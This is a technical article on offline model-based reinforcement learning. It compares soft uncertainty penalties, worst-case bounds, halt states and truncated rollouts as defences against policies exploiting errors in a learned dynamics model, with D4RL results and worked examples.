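# Soft uncertainty penalties, worst-case bounds, halt states and truncated rollouts: which stop a policy from exploiting a learned model, and at what cost

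## Learned models, uncertainty scores and four ways to respond to them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent practises partly or entirely in a learned simulator, usually a neural network fitted to recorded experience. The simulator makes some errors, and an agent that searches hard for reward tends to find the ones that raise its predicted reward. A common defence gives each prediction an uncertainty score, which should be high where the prediction may be wrong, and applies a rule when the score is high. The rules range from deducting a little reward to ending the episode. How much safer the stricter rules are depends heavily on how well the score identifies wrong predictions.

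### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent is in a state s, for instance the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot, and chooses an action a, such as the forces at its joints. The environment then produces a reward r, which is a single number, and a next state s′. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. A good policy has a high expected return, where the return adds up all later rewards with shrinking weights:

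G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights shrink. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from following a policy from that state onward.

Agents rarely know V and have to estimate it, normally with a second neural network. Waiting until the end of an episode for the full return is slow, so many methods update the estimate after every step, moving V(s) toward r + γV(s′). That target contains another estimate, V(s′), which may be just as wrong. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it spreads an error at one state to the states that lead there. A program can also collect several rewards first and bootstrap only from the state it reaches after them. Nothing follows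 a terminal state, so the program sets its value to zero instead of estimating it.

### Practising inside a learned model

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must choose a policy before it acts in the real environment, using only a fixed dataset of steps (s, a, r, s′) that another policy produced.

The model-based approach starts by training a dynamics model on the dataset. This network takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and usually the reward. The agent then practises on simulated rollouts of h steps. At each step, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the outcome, and the next step starts from the predicted state. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this approach is attractive because the model does not depend on which policy gathered the data, so an agent can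 reach high returns even with data from a policy that acted at random.

To improve on the recorded behaviour, though, the agent has to take actions that are not in the record, where the model has the least data to support its predictions. Some of these predictions will be too high and others too low, and a policy optimized for high predicted return moves toward the ones that are too high. In the real environment, the agent would try the action, get less return than predicted and revise its estimate, but offline it gets no such correction. The policy can then get a high predicted return by going where the learned model is wrong in its favour, which is called model exploitation.

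It is easy to produce a policy that exploits a learned model. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside learned models for 500 iterations with no safeguard, then compared the return the model predicted with the return in the true simulator. They kept the five policies with the worst overestimates as test material.

Exploitation is also hard to rule out in principle. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy has a strictly higher return than another under the model but a strictly lower one under the true dynamics. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a pair exists unless the model and the true dynamics rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting attention to near-optimal policies does not remove the problem. The reversal may be tiny, however, and a second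 result limits its size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's distribution over next states is never off by more than δ, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Then the margin of any reversal is at most about δ/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.001, this limit is 0.1 out of a maximum return of 10 when γ = 0.9, but 10 out of 100 when γ = 0.99, so looking ten times further ahead raises it from 1% to 10% of the maximum return.

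### Scores from several networks and from one

An uncertainty score u(s,a) is a number computed from the learned model that should be high where its prediction for state s and action a may be wrong. The prediction may be uncertain because the model has seen too little data (epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove) or because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data removes). Even a perfect model of a fair coin gives heads a probability of one half. Penalizing epistemic uncertainty keeps the agent near what the data cover, whereas penalizing aleatoric uncertainty teaches it to avoid gambles, including good ones whose odds the model predicts correctly.

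The usual score for ignorance comes from an ensemble: several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where data are plentiful, training pulls the networks toward the same answer. Where there are none, each extrapolates in its own way, and their disagreement serves as the score. If network i predicts the next state μᵢ and the average prediction is μ̄, a standard form is

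u(s,a) = √( (1/N) Σᵢ ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² ).

One variant uses the largest distance between any two networks' predictions. Another combines the disagreement between networks with the randomness that each network predicts. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which builds a simulator for real robots, computes the two separately. Singh (2026) read the released code and reports in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* that only the disagreement reaches the policy.

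Lu and colleagues tested these scores by measuring the rank correlation between score and true prediction error, where 1 means the score ranks the errors perfectly and 0 means no relation. On data from policies that the model had not been trained on, the ensemble score that includes predicted randomness reached 0.82 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and 0.79 for Hopper, a one-legged jumper. On rollouts of the exploitative policies, it stayed at 0.79 for Hopper but fell to 0.61 for HalfCheetah. This drop matters more than the averages because a safeguard has to catch those rollouts.

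Some safeguards also need the uncertainty score to reflect the size of the model's errors, not just their order. In Singh's test, disagreement within the ensemble ranked the robot simulator's errors very well (a rank correlation of 0.90 over a hundred steps) but badly understated their size. If the ensemble's spread were an accurate standard deviation, about 68% of true values would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction, but on the released model only 4.6% did. This is partly because the five networks share most of their layers and differ only at the end, so they can disagree only about what the shared layers pass on. A threshold on the score can still work when the scale is wrong, because it depends only on the order. The weight on a reward penalty can correct for a constant factor, but here the understatement grows with the length of the rollout. Singh trained no policy,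 so the practical effect remains unknown.

Ensembles take a lot of compute to run. A second family of scores, based on distance awareness, needs only one network. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) calls a network distance-aware if some summary of its output reflects how far an input lies from the training data. Ordinary classifiers lack this property because their confidence depends on distance from the boundary between classes, so they can be most confident about inputs that resemble nothing they were trained on. Ensembles can lack it too. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) shows an ensemble whose uncertainty is high along the boundary and low everywhere else. To make a network distance-aware, designers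 end it with a component, often a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Raw distance between two images or sensor readings means little, so the component measures distance between the internal representations that the earlier layers produce.

Those earlier layers can make the score unreliable. Training leads them to keep the differences that help with the training examples, with little reason to keep any others. If a novel input differs from a familiar one only in a discarded respect, the two have similar internal representations and get nearly the same score. This is called feature collapse. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, tested two such networks on photographs of objects, with pictures of house numbers as the novel inputs. Without a constraint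 on the early layers, one network scored the novel picture higher than the familiar one 49.8% of the time, which is about chance. With a constraint that keeps distances inside the network roughly proportional to distances between inputs, the figure was 95.9%. Both versions were more than 93% accurate on the familiar photographs, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The two versions also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement. The other network reached 87.6% without the constraint, which suggests that collapse is a matter of degree.

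A blind spot is a region where the model is wrong but the uncertainty score is low. A region far from the data is not necessarily a blind spot. Lu and colleagues found that ensemble scores detect large prediction errors better than they detect distance from the dataset. The ensemble score ranked a step from the worst 5% above an ordinary one about 91% of the time when "worst" meant the largest errors, and 83% when it meant the greatest distance from the data. They suspect that feature collapse explains the lower figure. Some of the distant predictions were accurate, however, and an agent that can use them learns more than one that must stay close to the data.

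### The D4RL benchmark

Much of the evidence on how to respond to an uncertainty score comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tests released so that researchers could compare offline methods on the same data. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for evaluating the finished policy. The most common tasks in this literature are Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, three simulated bodies that must move forward. Their datasets differ in how they were collected. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, and "medium" data from a policy whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded during training up to that level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts.

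Results appear as a normalized score, which rescales the average return so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100:

100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135, so a policy with an average return of 6,000 scores about 50.6. Scores can exceed 100 because the reference expert is just one well-trained agent.

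*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) still lists D4RL among the field's popular benchmarks, but D4RL has two weaknesses for evaluating uncertainty scores. Fu and colleagues, who created it, say that it does not explore random environments in depth, so a method whose score treats randomness as ignorance loses little performance on it. Researchers can also use the simulator to try many settings of a safeguard and report the best, which a designer with only the dataset cannot do. Fu and colleagues warn that this practice makes methods look better than they will be in use.

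### The four responses

Given a score, designers have tried four kinds of rule.

- A soft penalty subtracts λ·u(s,a) from the predicted reward, where λ is the penalty weight, and lets the agent carry on.
- A worst-case bound replaces an estimate with a pessimistic one, such as a lower confidence bound (the estimate minus β times its estimated error) or the ensemble minimum, the lowest prediction of any network in the ensemble.
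- A halt state is an artificial state with low reward, which the agent enters when the score passes a threshold and can never leave.
- Truncation stops the simulated rollout when the score passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps, and uses the learned value of the last state in place of everything that would have followed.

Halt states and truncated rollouts are easy to confuse because both cut an episode short. A halt state terminates the episode and fixes the value of everything afterwards at zero or at a penalty, whereas truncation bootstraps from an estimate of that value.

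Murphy compares MOPO, which uses a soft penalty, with MOReL, which uses a halt state, and notes that the same guarantee holds for both. If the score is never smaller than the model's true error, the return the agent computes is a lower bound on the return it will really get. This condition fails in a blind spot, where the score is smaller than the error.

### Four actions

Suppose an agent must make a single choice among four actions. It sees each action's predicted reward and uncertainty score, but not its true reward.

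| Action | Predicted reward | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| C | 4 | −2 | 0.3 |
| D | 10 | −5 | 0.9 |

Action A is unremarkable, and the model has plenty of data on it. B is the best of the four, and the model happens to be right about it despite having little data. The model is badly wrong about D, and D's uncertainty score is correspondingly high. The model overrates C by 6 points, but C's uncertainty score is barely higher as a result.

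With no safeguard, the agent takes D and gets a true reward of −5. A soft penalty with λ = 5 lowers D's value to 10 − 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, which is still above C's 2.5. D and C tie at λ = 10. Between 10 and 15 the agent takes C, whose true reward is −2. C and A tie at λ = 15, and above that the agent takes A, whose true reward is 1. Raising λ therefore increases the true reward, but between 10 and 15 the agent still exploits the model, through an action with a low uncertainty score instead of a high one. The agent never takes B at any λ, because C has both a higher predicted reward and a lower uncertainty score.

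A lower confidence bound with β = λ gives the same ranking in this example, since both rules subtract the same multiple of the same number. The rankings can differ only over several steps, where it matters whether a rule subtracts from each reward or from an estimate of the whole return.

The next case is a halt state bad enough that the agent prefers any action that avoids it to any that leads to it. A threshold of 0.5 rules out B and D, so the agent picks C. A threshold of 0.2 leaves only A. Raising the threshold to 0.7 readmits B, but C is still allowed and scores higher. Every threshold that allows B also allows C, so no setting makes the agent pick B here either.

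Truncation with a threshold of 0.5, by contrast, stops the simulation at D without penalizing the agent. If the program keeps that last step, D goes into the training data with its predicted reward of 10 plus the discounted value of the next state. In a one-step problem there is no next state, so D has the highest total, at 10. If the program discards the step, D gets no simulated sample and keeps whatever value the value network assigns to it, which could be high or low. Truncation limits the errors that would have accumulated after D, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid D itself.

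### What a rule cannot separate

In the one-step case, each of these rules assigns an action a number that depends only on its predicted reward and its uncertainty score. Two actions that agree in both get the same number, whatever their true rewards are, so the failure to find B is not due to poorly chosen settings.

If the table had a fifth action, E, with predicted reward 4, true reward 4 and score 0.3, the agent could not distinguish it from C. Any rule strict enough to reject C would also reject E. The best a rule could do with the pair is choose between them at random, for an average true reward of 1, which A offers without the risk. Refusing or undervaluing behaviour that would have been good is called over-conservatism, and here a rule cannot close the blind spot at C without being over-conservative about E. Researchers have used the same kind of reasoning to prove a lower bound on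 refusals by robot safety filters.

The agent can see a difference between B and C, so one could write a rule that prefers B. The rule would have to favour the option with the lower predicted reward and the higher uncertainty score. None of the four responses does this, with good reason, since the same rule would select the trap if B and C exchanged their true rewards.

The same argument applies over several steps, to whole sequences of predicted rewards and scores, except that strict rules can have one advantage. If every path into a blind spot passes through states with high uncertainty scores, a halt state can keep the policy from reaching it, even though the blind spot itself would not trigger the halt. Experiments would have to show whether real blind spots are surrounded by such states.

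Choosing better between C and E requires information that the uncertainty score doesn't contain. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gets some of it from people, who can often see at a glance that a simulated rollout breaks the laws of physics. People pick the more plausible of two rollouts, and the method uses their choices to correct the dynamics model itself. This reduced exploitation in several small environments. To limit the number of questions, the method uses an uncertainty score to decide where corrections are most needed, so blind spots, where the score is low, would presumably get few corrections.

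## Soft penalties: MOPO and its retuning

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derived a soft penalty from a bound on how much a learned model can overestimate a policy's return. The bound requires an uncertainty estimate that is never below the model's error, and it determines the penalty weight λ. The implementation they tested used an estimate without that property and a λ chosen by trial. Its D4RL results were far below those reported for MOReL, which uses a halt state. In 2021 Lu and colleagues nearly doubled the implementation's average score by changing its settings, which removed most of MOReL's apparent advantage.

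### From model error to a bound on return

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the learned model. To compare them, Yu and colleagues consider episodes that run in the model for j steps and in the real environment from then on. With j = 0 the whole episode is real. Raising j by one moves a single transition into the model and leaves everything after it real, so the return changes only because the agent lands in a different state. The size of the change depends on

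Δ(s,a) = E_model[V(s′)] − E_real[V(s′)],

where V is the policy's true value function. Adding up the changes for every j gives the whole gap:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · E[Δ(s₀,a₀) + γΔ(s₁,a₁) + γ²Δ(s₂,a₂) + …].

The average is over the policy's rollouts in the model. The equation is exact, and an error affects it only if the policy encounters that error in those rollouts.

Nobody can compute Δ offline, because it depends on the real dynamics, but one can limit its size. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no state is worth more than r_max/(1−γ), so

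|Δ(s,a)| ≤ r_max/(1−γ) · d(s,a),

where d is the total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions over next states (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap). This version has a drawback in a deterministic environment, where the real next state is a single point: any prediction that misses the point, however narrowly, has d = 1. Yu and colleagues also give a version that charges less for near misses. It assumes that similar states have similar values, which they say a designer generally cannot verify.

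The proof then assumes that the designer has a score u with u(s,a) ≥ d(s,a) everywhere. With λ = γ·r_max/(1−γ), the penalized reward r − λu subtracts at least as much at each step as the model's error could have added. The penalized return is therefore a lower bound on the real return of every policy, including policies that exploit the model.

A lower bound can be so loose that maximizing it produces a poor policy. To limit this loss, Yu and colleagues compare π̂, the policy with the highest penalized return, with any other policy π:

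J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ·U(π),

where U(π) is the total discounted score along π's rollouts in the model. One λU(π) allows for the model underrating π, and the other is the penalty itself. The model should be accurate along the path of the policy that collected the data, so U is small for that policy and the agent should do about as well or better. If the best policy goes through places where the model has little data, the agent may miss it.

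### How a predicted reward outbids a penalty

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the theory gives λ = 99. Suppose the model predicts with certainty that an action leads to a state worth the maximum of 100, but the real state is worth 0. The mistake adds 0.99 × 100 = 99 to the action's predicted value. Since the predicted and real outcomes do not overlap, u must be at least 1, so the penalty subtracts at least 99 and cancels the false gain. With λ = 5 and u = 1, the penalty subtracts only 5 and leaves a false gain of 94. Training on penalized rewards still favors an action whose predicted gain is larger than its penalty, so a finite λ stops exploitation only up to some size of error.

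The problem is worse over several steps, because the gain can last much longer than the penalty. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a fallen robot is upright again, then correctly predicts how an upright robot walks. Only the recovery step has a high uncertainty score, so the policy is penalized heavily for that step alone and still collects the rewards of all the later ones.

Using the prescribed weight would prevent this wherever u bounds the error, but it would also heavily penalise good behaviour. At λ = 99, a policy with a score of 0.02 at every step loses 1.98 per step, more than the highest reward it could earn. Some designers combine a low weight with a prohibitive one. In its analysis, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty proportional to the score when the score is below a threshold, and a penalty as large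 as the highest possible value when it is above.

### MOPO in practice

With only offline data, a designer cannot check that a score bounds the model's error. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) keeps MOPO's penalty but replaces its score with the distance to the nearest recorded examples. This new score cannot be verified as an upper bound either.

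MOPO's own score comes from an ensemble of networks that each predict an average next state and a variance around it. The score is the largest of these variances, expressed as a standard deviation. Yu and colleagues say that it "lacks theoretical guarantees". A network learns its variance from the same data as its average, and both are extrapolations far from that data, so a network can predict a low variance where its average is wrong. Taking the largest value helps only if at least one network predicts a high variance there. It is also unclear what the score measures. Predicted variance is nominally an estimate of randomness, but the D4RL bodies move deterministically, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that different papers have interpreted this kind of penalty as aleatoric, epistemic or both.

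Without a true bound on the model's error, there is no theoretical reason to prefer the λ from the proof. Yu and colleagues advise a larger weight if the uncertainty score understates the error and a smaller one if it overstates it. They tried λ = 1 and λ = 5, each with rollouts of 1 and 5 steps, and reported the best combination for each dataset, with two exceptions where other weights worked better. The short rollouts also depart from the proof, which concerns returns over whole episodes in the model. MOPO starts each rollout from a recorded state and relies on its value network after the last step, so it uses truncation as well as a penalty.

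The penalty mattered most when the task required behaviour that the data did not contain. Yu and colleagues took recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it also favoured jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, and MOPO reached 4,141. In a similar test, the four-legged Ant had to run at 30 degrees to its recorded direction, and MOPO reached 2,502 with the penalty and 19 without it. On HalfCheetah's ordinary medium-replay data, the penalty made almost no difference (6,418 against 6,409).

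They also ran a version whose score was the model's true prediction error, taken from the simulator. Compared with the ordinary score, this raised the return on the medium-replay data by about a tenth, to 7,092, but slightly lowered it on the jumping task. With only three runs per task, these comparisons are rough, but they give no sign that blind spots in the ordinary score were MOPO's main problem on these tasks.

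MOPO did badly on Hopper's medium-expert data. Its normalized score was 23.7, compared with 56.0 for the method it extends, which has no penalty, and 111.9 for a policy trained to imitate the data. According to the theory, MOPO should have done about as well as the policies that produced the data. Either the uncertainty score or the settings had to be at fault, and the later retuning suggests it was the settings.

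### Six scores compared with true error

Lu and colleagues compared six uncertainty scores, including MOPO's and the one MOReL uses. Two others measure the spread of the whole ensemble, which combines disagreement between the networks with the randomness they predict. The last two use the networks' full probability distributions. Log-likelihood variance measures how much the networks differ in the probability they assign to one sampled outcome, and leave-one-out divergence measures how far one network's distribution is from that of the rest.

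To test the scores under exploitation, they took model rollouts of their five exploitative policies, loaded each state and action into the true simulator, and ran it for one step to get the true outcome. The difference between the true next state and the model's is the model's error at that step. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and this error, next to the result on ordinary recordings from policies the model had not seen.

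| Uncertainty score | HalfCheetah, recordings | HalfCheetah, exploitative | Hopper, recordings | Hopper, exploitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
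| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The last two scores are close to useless on HalfCheetah. The other four differ little. When the data come from exploitative policies, all four drop by about 0.2 on HalfCheetah but barely change on Hopper, so the choice among those four matters less than the environment.

Even the correlations in the exploitative columns may be too favourable. Lu and colleagues trained those policies without a penalty, so training did not favour rollouts with low uncertainty scores. A policy trained with a penalty gains most from errors that the score misses, so it could well end up on rollouts where the correlation is lower. Testing this would require repeating the replay with penalized policies.

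MOPO does more than keep the agent close to its recorded data, because ensemble scores detect prediction errors better than they detect distance from that data. Lu and colleagues found the largest difference for the worst 10% of steps, where the ensemble standard deviation was right about 90% of the time for errors and 79% for distance. For the worst 1%, the two figures were nearly equal (93% and 90%).

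In the same experiment, the ensemble standard deviation had an average precision of 0.40 as an alarm for the worst 5% of errors. Averaged over possible thresholds, roughly 40% of the steps that set off the alarm were among the worst 5%, and the rest were false alarms. For the worst 1%, the figure was 25%. A false alarm reduces the reward somewhat under a soft penalty but ends the episode under a halt state.

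Lu and colleagues found another reason not to end episodes early. Errors within a rollout came in spikes, and the model often predicted accurately again afterwards. Yu and colleagues had similarly argued that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, which a halt state forbids. But accurate predictions after a spike don't make the rollout realistic. If the spike put the robot in a state it could not have reached, the accurate steps that follow are part of the false gain, as with the fallen robot. A soft penalty keeps these misleading steps as well as the useful ones.

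### The retuning

Researchers distrusted long rollouts because errors can build up along them. If the errors are mostly separate spikes and the penalty catches them, longer rollouts may help because they give the agent more practice with its current policy. Lu and colleagues tested this with an automatic search over the type of uncertainty score, λ, the rollout length h (up to 50 steps) and the number of networks (up to 15). The search took about 200 hours on one graphics processor for each dataset. Some of the results are below, alongside scores from their own runs of MOPO with its original settings.

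| Dataset | Original λ and h | Retuned λ and h | Normalized score before | Normalized score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 1 and 5 | 39.08 and 43 | 24.9 | 105.8 |
| Hopper medium | 5 and 5 | 37.28 and 42 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 1 and 5 | 5.90 and 5 | 66.7 | 90.8 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 1 and 1 | 2.48 and 47 | 37.6 | 65.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 1 and 1 | 5.92 and 6 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
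| Average of all twelve | | | 34.2 | 65.2 |

The improvement was statistically significant on nine of the twelve datasets. On HalfCheetah, only the medium-expert score rose much, from 67.6 to 104.2.

Weights for different types of uncertainty score are not comparable, because the scores have different scales. On Hopper's medium-expert data, however, the search kept MOPO's own type of score and chose a λ nearly eight times the largest value in the original grid. The resulting agent scored 105.8, close to imitation on the same data. A heavy penalty does little harm there, since half the recordings come from an expert and the agent can do well without leaving them. The medium data are a better test of whether a heavily penalized agent can still improve on its recordings. Imitation scored 29.0 on them, and the retuned agent scored 69.3.

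Part of the improvement may be luck. For Hopper's medium-replay data, the search selected λ = 5.90 and h = 5, with MOPO's type of score and its usual seven networks. Yu and colleagues had tried nearly the same settings, λ = 5 and h = 5, but preferred λ = 1. Results on this dataset vary so much between runs that a handful of runs can easily rank two settings in the wrong order.

### Choosing λ without the real environment

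A designer with only recordings could not run such a search, so Lu and colleagues also tried a single configuration for every dataset: the ensemble standard deviation, rollouts of 20 steps, and a rule that adjusts λ during training to keep the average penalty near a fixed target. It averaged 49.0, so about half of the improvement did not depend on tuning for each dataset separately. Choosing the better of two such configurations for each dataset raised the average to 57.8, but that choice requires the true simulator.

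A later robot experiment shows that the useful range of λ can be narrow. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained walking policies for a four-legged robot in the learned simulator whose scores Singh later examined. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high predicted rewards but collided or failed to walk under the true dynamics. At 2.0 or above, the robot mostly stood still or made small, ineffective movements. At 1.0, it learned to walk well. The paper lists as a limitation that λ needs careful, possibly task-specific tuning.

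The model's predictions are a poor guide to the right λ. Policies trained with the weakest penalties had high predicted rewards and the worst falls, so a designer who picked λ by predicted return would tend to pick an exploitative policy. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the training with its own model of the robot and found the same pattern in simulation, where a stronger penalty lowered both the uncertainty and the predicted reward. Choosing λ takes some evidence from outside the model, such as a few trials on the real robot.

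### Soft penalties against MOReL's halt state

Retuning raised MOPO's average on the twelve datasets to 65.2, from the 34.2 that Lu and colleagues got with its original settings. MOReL's reported average was 64.4, so its lead over the original MOPO may reflect tuning rather than its harder rule. The MOReL figure also comes from a newer version of D4RL (v2), in which the Hopper recordings have higher returns, while the retuned agent learned from the older one (v0). MOReL averages 87.8 on the four Hopper datasets, against 69.5 for retuned MOPO, but 52.7 on the other eight, against 63.0. Better Hopper data could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the methods. Later comparisons try to avoid the mismatch. For example, *VIPO* (2025), which introduces a newer method with higher scores on most of these tasks, uses results for MOPO retrained on v2.

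MOPO and MOReL use different policy-training algorithms as well as different rules. Lu and colleagues could not find the halt state in MOReL's released code, and they write that MOReL's lead over the original MOPO may have come from its policy training or its dynamics model. The results of 2020 and 2021 therefore give no good reason to think that a hard rule prevents exploitation better than a well-tuned soft one.

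The distinction between soft and hard rules is not sharp either. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) prove in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a sufficiently pessimistic offline agent behaves approximately as if it had to stay where there are data, and their proof covers both MOPO and MOReL. In experiments with other offline methods, they found that agents trained on Hopper data with all rewards set to zero or reversed often did better than the policies that had collected the data. Staying near the recorded data was enough to keep the body from falling. This may partly explain why the search chose such heavy penalties for Hopper, and it makes Hopper scores an unreliable measure of how well a rule separates good predictions from bad ones. A fair test of soft against hard rules would give both the same data, dynamics model, uncertainty score and tuning effort, and would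 include tasks like the jumping HalfCheetah, where an agent that stays near the recorded data cannot do well.

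## Lower confidence bounds and ensemble minima

Yu and colleagues had to choose MOPO's penalty weight by trial. In small or strongly structured problems, the weight can be calculated statistically. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved that if an agent subtracts a large enough confidence width from every value estimate, the return it loses depends only on the uncertainty along the best policy's path. No such formula exists for neural networks, so designers use the spread or minimum of an ensemble's estimates. These substitutes score well on benchmarks, but the few available measurements show that they seldom satisfy the proof's condition.

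### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At step h it computes

Q̂ₕ(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + Ê[V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)] − Γₕ(s,a),

where r̂ and Ê are estimates from the dataset and Γ is the confidence width. The algorithm limits the result to the range of possible returns, takes the highest Q̂ₕ(s,a) over all actions as V̂ₕ(s), and moves on to step h−1. Without Γ, this would be ordinary value iteration.

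The proof depends on a single event: at every state, action and step, the estimate of r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) lies within Γ of its true expected value. The designer picks a failure probability ξ and must make Γ wide enough that the event holds for at least a fraction 1−ξ of the datasets that could have been drawn. When it does hold, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 · E[Γ₁(s₁,a₁) + … + Γ_H(s_H,a_H)],

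where π* is the best policy and the expectation follows π* through the real environment. The left-hand side is the regret, the return lost by not following the best policy.

The case of a single choice shows why the other paths drop out. Let μₐ be the true value of action a, μ̂ₐ its estimate and bₐ its width. If a* is the best action and â is the one with the highest lower bound, then

μ_â ≥ μ̂_â − b_â ≥ μ̂_a* − b_a* ≥ μ_a* − 2b_a*.

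The first inequality holds because no true value lies below its bound, the second because â has the highest bound, and the third because the estimate for a* is too low by at most b_a*. The widths of the other actions do not affect the result. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this short proof in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and regard it as folklore.

An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate has no such protection. Suppose 100 actions all have a true value of 0 and the dataset contains one noisy trial of each, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be 2.51 on average. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent uses the same data to estimate the values and to choose among them, so it tends to pick an action whose error is large and positive. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, and it is the main statistical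 cause of model exploitation.

Like MOPO's guarantee, this one allows almost any loss if the dataset does not cover the best policy's path. For this reason, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of such results, treats coverage as the binding constraint in offline learning.

### Where β comes from, and what inflating it does

For a single choice among k actions, Xiao and colleagues use the width β/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data and

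β = √(2 log(k/δ)).

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chance that any of the k true values lies below its bound is then at most δ. With 100 actions and δ = 0.05, β is 3.9. The width is 3.9 for an action with one trial, 0.39 for one with 100, and 0.039 for one with 10,000. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises β only to 4.3. A hand-set λ isn't tied to an error rate in this way, and an ensemble's spread need not shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

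The formulas for problems with several steps are harder to use because the designer must supply a constant. For problems with finitely many states, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a width of C·H·log(HSA/δ)/√n, where S and A count the states and actions and C is that constant. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, Jin and colleagues use a β that grows in proportion to d·H, again with an unspecified constant. Steier warns that using a deep network's features in such formulas breaks their assumptions and can produce misleading confidence. The theory is strongest for finite problems, where Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that model-based methods are statistically optimal even when data are scarce.

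With neural networks, a designer who suspects that the spread understates the error can raise β. In the robot simulator that Singh examined, only 4.6% of true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, so the spread would be about 17 times too small if the errors were normal. Placing the bound two standard deviations of the actual error below the estimate would require a β of about 35.

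Inflation works poorly when the spread is far too small in only one place. In the table of four actions from the first section, the model overrates C by 6 and C's uncertainty score is 0.3, so β must be at least 20 for C's lower bound not to exceed its true value. At β = 20 all four bounds hold, and the agent takes A, which loses 2 compared with the best action, B. But B's width is then 20 × 0.6 = 12, so the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 24. Correcting the bound on C widens the bounds on every action, and the agent passes over B because B's bound is so wide.

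### A small deduction over a long horizon

In problems without a fixed end, deducting c at every step lowers a policy's value by c/(1−γ). If c is 0.1, the total deduction is 1 when γ = 0.9, 10 when γ = 0.99 and 100 when γ = 0.999. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a policy earns a reward of 0.50 per step, for a value of 50. After the deduction, it appears to be worth 40. A second policy that earns 0.42 per step in states the data covers well, with almost no deduction, appears to be worth 42. The agent chooses the second policy and loses 8 in value, even though the model's estimate for the first policy was correct before the deduction.

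Whether a total deduction of 10 is excessive depends on how the errors combine. If they were independent from step to step, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, their discounted sum would have a standard deviation of 0.1/√(1−γ²), or about 0.7, and the total deduction would be 14 times that. Real errors are not independent, since a network that is wrong at one state is often wrong in the same direction at the next, and training a policy to maximize predicted return favors errors that add up. Even so, bounding each step separately allows every error to be at its worst at the same time, which a worst case over whole world models need not do.

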